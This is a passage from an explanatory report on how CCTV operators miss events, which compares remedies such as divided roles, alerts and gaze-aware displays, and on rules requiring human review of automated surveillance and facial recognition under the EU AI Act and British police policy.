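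An extra screen does not replace a second operator. Schreibers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people handling an incident had an additional monitor for spotting new ones. They found the monitor comfortable, but it did not improve their performance. In a control room where three operators shared 1,100 camera views, they called the police about an incident and then immediately went back to the other cameras. This left the other views unwatched for less time, but nobody was following the incident when the police arrived.

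Two operators who both choose what to watch may choose the same things. Stainer and colleagues found that the two Dundee operators' choices of camera were most alike at night, possibly because both expected trouble at the nightclubs. Clearly dividing the work between operators would prevent this overlap.

In the best test so far, pairs in the Laval simulator did only about as well when they split the work by type of incident as when they split the cameras. But everyone had a target in both arrangements. A fair test would compare pairs in which both people watch a suspect with pairs in which one person follows the suspect and the other has no target.

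### Specific questions

Hodgetts and colleagues note that people search less efficiently when they know less about what they are looking for, which is a problem when an employer tells operators only to "do surveillance". More specific questions could prepare operators for some events they would not otherwise expect. For example, an operator asked "Is anyone on the tracks?" knows where to look and what to look for.

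The best evidence that telling people what to look for helps them notice it comes from the brain scans. Radiologists who were told what kind of lesion to look for missed far fewer than colleagues doing routine readings. But telling people to watch the waiting-room video for a crime or for anything unusual did not change how many noticed two men changing places. Neither instruction told them to watch for changes in identity, and "unusual" may be too broad to change where people look.

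The questions work best when operators get them before they start watching. When researchers asked people about an object they had just failed to notice, people's answers were only slightly better than guesses. A supervisor who wants to know whether a platform is clear should therefore ask the operator to look again rather than to remember what was there.

A question can also mislead. Hillstrom and colleagues warn that wrong expectations harm the review of footage, and Hodgetts and colleagues describe a British training course that teaches operators to ask colleagues open-ended questions, so that they don't pass on their own stereotypes. An open-ended question can still be specific about a place. For example, "What is the man by the ticket machine doing?" is better than "Is that man picking pockets?" because it doesn't suggest an answer.

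Each question takes time and narrows what the operator looks for. After a football match, an operator checking for fights between fans may be slower to notice a fire. Supervisors could reduce this risk by changing the questions during a shift and leaving some periods without questions. They could also ask about views they know are empty, which would show how often operators report things that aren't there. These ideas still need testing on surveillance video.

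### Alerts that show their likelihood

An alert can prevent inattentional blindness for events that the detector recognises by drawing attention to the right picture. *I spy with my AI* (2023) describes a test of this in a virtual-reality control room. Software brought forward the video streams in which it had detected something and drew a rectangle around each target. People performed better with this help, and their own reports and changes in their pupils suggested that the work was less demanding. This doesn't show that people will notice events that aren't highlighted, and the earlier experiments with marked medical images suggest that they may notice fewer of them.

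Reliable confidence information left people with more spare attention in a simulation by Dadashi's team. A score for how closely an object resembles a gun is not enough, because it doesn't show how often alerts with that score are real.

Past results would be a better guide. Suppose a depot's last 1,000 trespassing alerts included ten real ones:

| Detector's score (illustrative values) | Alerts | Real trespassers | What the operator could see |
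|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 9 | "About 1 in 11 alerts like this is real" |
| Low | 900 | 1 | "About 1 in 900 alerts like this is real" |

An operator with little time would find nine of the ten trespassers by opening one-tenth of the alerts, but the tenth trespasser would become easier to ignore. The method also needs enough real events to calculate the rates. A site with one armed intruder a year would need decades of data, so the method could give useful figures for trespassing but not for guns.

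Unreliable software can make operators perform worse than they would without it. Hillstrom and colleagues cite a review by Wickens and Dixon, which suggested that this happens when an aid is right less than 70 per cent of the time. Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when events are rare, so this threshold doesn't mean that 70 per cent of alerts have to be real.

Another idea is to show operators fewer alerts when they are busy. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes this for submarine crews who monitor cyberattacks. The system would estimate the crew's workload from data such as the submarine's depth and the number of nearby vessels, and hold back low-value alerts when the workload was high. A control room could similarly hold back litter alerts while an operator deals with a stabbing. The proposal is untested,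 and it would hide some alerts when operators were least able to notice the events on their own.

Displays can also help operators notice changes that happen while they are looking elsewhere. Hodgetts and colleagues describe a military radar tool that lists every recent change, giving operators a second chance to notice them. The tool addresses change blindness, not inattentional blindness. Its list soon fills with trivial changes, and checking it may be more work than monitoring without the tool.

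### Gaze-aware displays

A gaze-aware display tracks the operator's eyes and points out neglected camera feeds. In *Gaze-aware cognitive assistant for multiscreen surveillance*, Tremblay, Lafond and colleagues used an eye tracker to calculate how long each camera had gone unwatched. This kind of display helps when the operator is looking at the wrong screen.

Alerting people to displays they have neglected has worked in a related task. Marois and colleagues describe EyeFrame, a system for people controlling between four and ten semi-autonomous search-and-rescue agents, each on its own map. It put a red frame around the maps that a person had neglected. People rescued more targets with it, especially when they had more than six agents to control. Scantracker, the Laval system for surveillance, changed how people looked at the cameras but did not help them detect more incidents, possibly because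 an incident in a street scene is harder to recognise than something on a map.

Four operators at Quebec City's airport tried Scantracker in a headset during 13 work sessions. The headset flashed yellow marks around neglected cameras, warned operators who stared at one camera for too long and prompted them to close their eyes for ten seconds when their vigilance seemed to drop. On a scale of 1 to 10, the operators rated the usefulness of the marks at 4.0 on average, the warnings at 2.3 and the prompts at 3.6. The average ratings in an earlier laboratory study were 7.0, 5.5 and 5.0. One operator said the headset was a useful reminder to check the cameras during other work. Another found it hard to concentrate on paperwork while waiting for the next alert.

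Four people are too few for a firm verdict, but the complaints point to some drawbacks. The headset was heavy, its tinted visor made a telephone display hard to read, and its alerts sometimes interrupted operators who had good reason to watch one camera. The system also does little about inattentional blindness, because it counts a picture as checked once the operator looks at it, even if the operator doesn't notice what is there.

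### Reviewing footage that raised no alert

To find the events a detector missed, somebody has to review footage that raised no alert. This review comes too late to stop an incident, but it can reveal a badly placed camera or a kind of event that both the detector and the operators keep missing.

Watching a random sample is the simplest approach, but it is slow. West Midlands PCC (2020), the office of an elected police commissioner in England, cites research in which specialist officers took an average of 59 minutes to review 18 minutes of footage. At that rate, reviewing 1 per cent of the 4,800 hours that 200 cameras record each day would take 157 hours, a full day's work for about 20 people. Most reviews would be quicker, because the officers in that research were looking for faces in crowds.

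Reviewers may also find no missed events in a sample even when the full footage contains many. If they find none in n randomly chosen clips, the true share of clips with a missed event could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 300 one-hour clips, that upper limit is 1 per cent. The 200 cameras record about 1.75 million hours a year, so more than 17,000 of those hours could contain a missed event.

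Reviewers can find more missed events by checking footage that almost triggered an alert. In the illustrative example with 200 cameras, the detector caught 95 per cent of real events at the medium threshold and 99 per cent at the low one. If it were used to detect trespassers at a site that has one a day, it would miss about 18 a year at the medium threshold, and about 15 of these would score between the two thresholds. Reviewers would have to check 180 clips a day to cover that range, which would take an hour and a half at half a minute each. If they spent the same time on a random sample of footage, they would find almost none of the 15.

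The reviewer would still be looking for 15 trespassers among some 66,000 clips a year, so the prevalence effect would cause some misses. Near-misses also reveal little about events the detector wasn't built to find, because a gun detector may give a knife attack a very low score. A sensible reviewer would therefore spend most of the time on near-misses and some on random clips, and would also check times when guards, passengers or the police reported something that raised no alert. A second AI model could do part of the checking if its false-alert rate were low enough.

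Evidence that regular review improves detection is scarce. Conklin and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which the system would keep every item it handled automatically and make people review a sample. They hope this would also prevent automation complacency but haven't tested it. ProtectUK, a British police advice service, tells organisations to include the review of out-of-hours footage in their CCTV procedures in case the threat level rises. This security advice isn't evidence that operators will notice more.

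### Comparing the methods

Dividing the roles should reduce inattentional blindness most directly, because it leaves one person without a primary task. Specific questions, test events and alerts should also reduce it, but only for the kinds of event they cover. Simpler pictures may help by making the primary task easier. Shorter watches, rotation and brief interruptions address fatigue. Fewer screens and gaze-aware displays mostly address overload and looking in the wrong place.

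| Method | Cause of misses it addresses | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer scenes | Overload, looking at the wrong screen | Surveillance video: higher detection rate with nine monitors than with 16 | More operators |
| Simpler pictures | Overload, perhaps inattentional blindness | Borrowed: faster searches of less cluttered photographs | Moving cameras, less of the site in view |
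| Short watches and rotation | Vigilance decrement, fatigue | Surveillance video: some groups decline over 90 minutes; the exact limits are mostly advice | About a quarter more staff time for 20-minute watches, more handovers |
| Brief interruptions | Vigilance decrement | Borrowed: a theory of vigilance, with mixed results from interruptions | Events missed during the interruption, slower decisions afterwards |
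| Inserted test events | Prevalence effect; inattentional blindness for similar events | Surveillance video: no significant benefit among 73 people | False alarms, distraction, realistic fakes |
| Divided roles | Inattentional blindness | Surveillance video: no clear benefit in a simulator; borrowed: people without a counting task miss much less | A second person during incidents |
| Specific questions | Inattentional blindness for the events they name | Borrowed: fewer missed lesions on brain scans | Time, less attention to other events |
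| Alerts that show their likelihood | Overload, distrust of alerts; inattentional blindness for events the detector recognises | Surveillance video: lower workload with reliable confidence information | Enough real events to calculate the likelihood, less attention to unmarked events |
| Gaze-aware displays | Looking at the wrong screen | Surveillance video: faster visual search but no more detections | Equipment, interruptions |
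| Review of unalerted footage | Any cause, but only after the event | Proposed: no test of its effect on detection | Many hours of staff time |

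## Rules that require human review of automated surveillance

Rules in the EU and Britain require a person to check the software for some kinds of surveillance, whereas managers can choose whether to rotate operators or insert test events. The requirement to have a reviewer is much more clearly defined than how well the reviewer must perform.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most software that identifies people at a distance by their faces. The Act calls this remote biometric identification. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

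- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it safely to a halt

A company can supply a stop button or a clear manual, but not good judgement. Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not.

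Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. One of them can be the person operating the system, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The waiver could therefore remove the second check where a mistake might lead to an arrest.

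The rule gives each checker a veto, which reduces wrongful stops but lets more wanted people go. Suppose each checker accepts 84 per cent of correct matches and 16 per cent of false ones, which corresponds to a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion. If they decide independently, the share that both accept is:

Correct matches: 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 71 per cent

False matches: 0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 2.6 per cent

A second check helps less if both checkers tend to make the same mistakes. In 2000 Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews in a flight simulator were about as prone to automation bias as people working alone. In 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, after software matched his driving-licence photograph to a picture from a shop's camera. A security contractor had also picked him out of a set of photographs, but this check added very little because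 the contractor had not seen the theft and had only watched the same footage.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to any of these systems. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed it. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

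The Act's list of prohibited practices has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only when strictly necessary for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The same part of the Act forbids any decision that harms a person's legal position if it rests solely on the system's output, so some human judgement is already required, though not from two people.

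A system that detects guns or abandoned bags does not identify anyone, so the two-person rule will not cover it. The rest of Article 14 will apply only if the system falls into another high-risk category.

### British police policy

British police use live facial recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, usually of people they are looking for. By November 2025, 13 forces had used it, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. They must follow guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales.

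The facial recognition software raises an alert when the similarity between two faces exceeds a threshold. According to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), an officer on the street then decides whether to approach the person, with help from the system's operator if necessary. The officer should consider anything that might have misled the software, such as poor light or a head covering. One officer can make the decision, so the British check is less demanding than the EU's two-person rule.

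A court has upheld the London Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. The force says in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. Under a similar rule for searches of recorded images, a person always decides whether a suggested match is correct.

The government plans to replace the current patchwork of rules with a specific law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, also describes plans for a code of practice and an independent regulator that could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The plans include independent tests of the technology for bias, but the announcement mentions no tests of the officers who review its matches.

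### The jobs that human review covers

People often speak of "human review" as one safeguard, but it covers several jobs that require different abilities:

| Job | Example | Does the attention research bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting false alerts | Seeing that the man on camera is not the man on the watchlist | Yes, especially research on rare targets and automation bias |
| Catching missed events | Noticing a knife attack that raised no alert | Yes, including research on inattentional blindness |
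| Judging proportionality | Deciding whether a minor offence justifies a stop | Only slightly, since a busy officer may decide in haste |
| Taking responsibility | Explaining a wrongful stop to a court | Indirectly, because it helps to show whether blame is fair |

Inattentional blindness is less of a problem when reviewers are rejecting false alerts, because the software has shown them where to look and they know the alert might be wrong. It matters much more for events that raise no alert, and a rule that only requires someone to check alerts does nothing to catch those events.

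With facial recognition, an officer has almost no chance of catching what the software misses. The Met's watchlists in 2026 usually listed 17,000 to 19,000 people, and nobody could memorise that many faces.

Judging proportionality is difficult even when the software is right. The Home Office says police used the technology at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. Even if all 86 matches were correct, whether they justified stopping the 79 people who were not arrested is a policing judgment that greater accuracy would not settle.

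Officers who judge one match at a time also cannot see patterns across many. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London between September 2024 and September 2025 were black. The Met said the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant. But if a third of the people passing the cameras were black, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance only about once in 300 times. That probability depends on who actually walked past, and someone has to examine the records as a whole to calculate it.

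### How officers have treated matches

Early trials in London suggested that human review worked poorly. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials in 2018 and 2019 and could analyse 42 matches for their 2019 report. Officers rejected 16 matches and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. Even if all 16 rejected matches were wrong, officers caught only 16 of at least 30 false matches. Fussey and Murray concluded that officers tended to presume they should intervene.

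The software has improved greatly since then. The entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) add up to about 2,880 alerts from some 4.6 million faces between 6 January and 16 October. Only 17 of the alerts were false, so alert precision was above 99 per cent. By contrast, fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts forwarded from the gun detector in Baltimore County's schools required a call to the police. These rates differ partly because people on a watchlist of 18,000 are far more common on London's streets than guns are in schools.

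High precision in one place may not carry over to another. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The scans produced one false match and did not directly lead to any arrests.

The improvement in precision is mostly the software's doing. The records contain much less evidence that officers have become better at rejecting false matches:

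| Period in London | False matches | Cases in which officers did not stop the person |
|---|---|---|
| Six trials, 2018 to 2019 | Up to 30 with a known outcome | At most 16 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | 10 | 4 |
| January to October 2026 | 17 | Possibly none |

The four people in the middle row may have walked away before anyone could stop them, so officers did not necessarily reject those matches. The last row is uncertain because the Met's record lists all 17 false alerts as "confirmed" without defining the word. In the College of Policing's terminology, it means officers discovered the mistake only after approaching the person, but the Met may just mean that staff were certain the alert was wrong.

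Even if officers rejected none of the 17 by looking at the pictures, they were not necessarily careless. The software raises an alert only when two faces look very similar. As it improves, it makes fewer obvious mistakes, and reviewers are left with the ones that are hard to spot.

Reviewers also have little reason to expect a mistake. False alerts are now rare, so the prevalence effect should make reviewers more likely to miss them. Suppose a reviewer can tell false matches from correct ones with a d′ of 2 and wants to make as few errors as possible. With 17 false alerts and about 2,860 true ones, the best criterion for calling a match false is:

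c = ln(2,860 ÷ 17) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.6

A reviewer with that criterion would reject about 6 per cent of the false matches, or one of the 17. With a neutral criterion, the reviewer would reject 14 of the 17 but also about 450 correct matches. The choice of criterion depends on how much harm a wrongful stop does compared with letting a wanted person go, and police leaders should make that choice openly rather than leave it to each officer.

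Reviewers can also differ considerably in skill. In 2015 David White and colleagues tested passport staff whose work included checking face-recognition results. Each had to decide whether any of eight faces suggested by software matched a photograph. They made mistakes on about half of the trials with adult faces, no better than untrained students. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate, which suggests that the right training or selection could help. Comparing one pair of faces, as officers on the street do, is probably easier.

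The most effective human check in London seems to come after an officer has approached the person. The Met says that none of its 12 false alerts in 2025 led to an arrest. Talking to someone or seeing an identity document gives an officer information that a second look at the same two pictures does not. But police have to stop the person first. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer who later brought the legal challenge against the Met, said officers held him for about 20 minutes near London Bridge in 2024 and let him go after he showed a copy of his passport. At Kenwood High School, police had already drawn their guns when the equivalent check took place.

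### Whether the rules promise too much

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that most rely on oversight that people cannot reliably provide. He cites evidence that people often miss an algorithm's errors and sometimes override its correct outputs.

Green also argues that these policies can do harm. A promise that someone will check every result makes a faulty system seem acceptable, so an agency may adopt software it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the manufacturer can blame the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash.

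The objection is strongest for missed events. People working alone in a simulator reported about a fifth of the incidents on eight cameras, so it would be unreasonable to hold an operator responsible for everything on 200. Disciplining operators for misses would not increase how much they can attend to at once.

Supporters of mandatory review can make a good case that human reviewers are useful for other tasks. Reviewers can reject clear errors, as those at Kenwood did within two minutes. They can also supply context that the software lacks, such as the fact that the man climbing the depot fence is an electrician who has lost his keys. A court can ask an officer to justify a stop and punish one who lied, which it cannot do with software. Removing an imperfect reviewer could also be much worse than keeping one, because the police would have to respond to every false alert.

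Rules can also require evidence that reviewers perform well. Green would probably accept much of this, since he proposes that agencies show that an algorithm is suitable and that people can oversee it before using it, and that the public be able to examine the evidence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do while that evidence is missing. It seems reasonable to demand the evidence first for a system that can send armed police to a school, but a trial with human review would do little harm for one that prompts a guard to look at a locked gate.

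Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, but it sets no limit on the share of false matches that reviewers may accept or of events that they may miss. Regulators may later turn "effectively" into a measurable standard. Without one, an agency could comply by giving a trained person a screen and a way to stop the system.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, audited the use of facial recognition by South Wales and Gwent police in 2025. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* quotes its finding that the forces had ensured "human oversight from trained staff". That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how many false matches the staff would reject. The regulator made 107 recommendations across five forces, according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior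 oversight*, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part.

### Testing the reviewer and the software together

The College of Policing says that the accuracy of facial recognition is made up of the software's accuracy and the human decision, but neither of its two measures reflects the human decision. The true recognition rate is the share of watchlisted people passing the camera who trigger a correct alert. If nine out of ten do, the rate is 90 per cent, even if an officer wrongly dismisses all nine alerts. The false alert rate is the share of all passers-by who trigger a false alert, whether or not an officer rejects it.

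Police could measure the combined result by extending a test they already use. They sometimes put officers or staff on a test list, called a Blue Watchlist, and send them through the crowd to see whether the software finds them. To test the reviewers as well, they could count how many of these people an officer approaches. They would also need false matches, which they could perhaps create by adding alerts that pair volunteers with photographs of people who look like them. The reviewers should not know which alerts are tests, and the volunteers would have to agree to be stopped.

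Real false alerts accumulate too slowly for this purpose. If reviewers rejected all 60 of 60 false matches, their true rate of accepting false matches could still be as high as about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At the 2026 rate, the Met would need nearly three years to collect 60. It could run 60 tests in a few weeks, but such frequent testing would make false matches seem more common and might make reviewers perform better than usual.

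Another proposal is to use random audits. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a system designed by Yusaku Fujii of Gunma University in Japan for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously. Before any of the AI's output leaves the city's system, the person requesting it must declare which cameras and times it covers and what it is for. An independent body, the Recorder, checks the declaration against the rules and logs its decision in a record that is hard to alter. The Recorder cannot see the footage or the output.

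This means that someone could claim to be looking for a missing child and use the output for something else. Fujii's answer is unannounced audits that compare the declaration with what the system released. Those caught could face fines, prosecution or public exposure. He says the expected cost of misuse should exceed the expected benefit. If auditors examine a share q of requests and always detect misuse, and a person gains B from it, the penalty S must satisfy:

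S > B ÷ q

If one request in 50 is audited, the penalty would have to exceed 50 times the gain. Fujii does not propose a single audit rate or penalty for every case. He relies on ordinary security to catch anyone who bypasses the system. The Recorder could also fall under the influence of the people it is supposed to check.

These audits would discourage deliberate misuse, but they would not reveal an event that both the software and the operator missed, because neither would have produced any output to audit.

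Auditors could adapt the idea to check how people review matches. They might take a random sample of matches that officers had accepted or rejected and ask facial examiners to judge them again without knowing the original decisions. The sample needs to include rejected matches because a wanted person who is let go is unlikely to complain. The results would be more useful for improving training and choosing a threshold than for punishing individuals. If officers were penalized for only one kind of error, they would probably make more of the other, such as letting more wanted people go to avoid wrongful stops.
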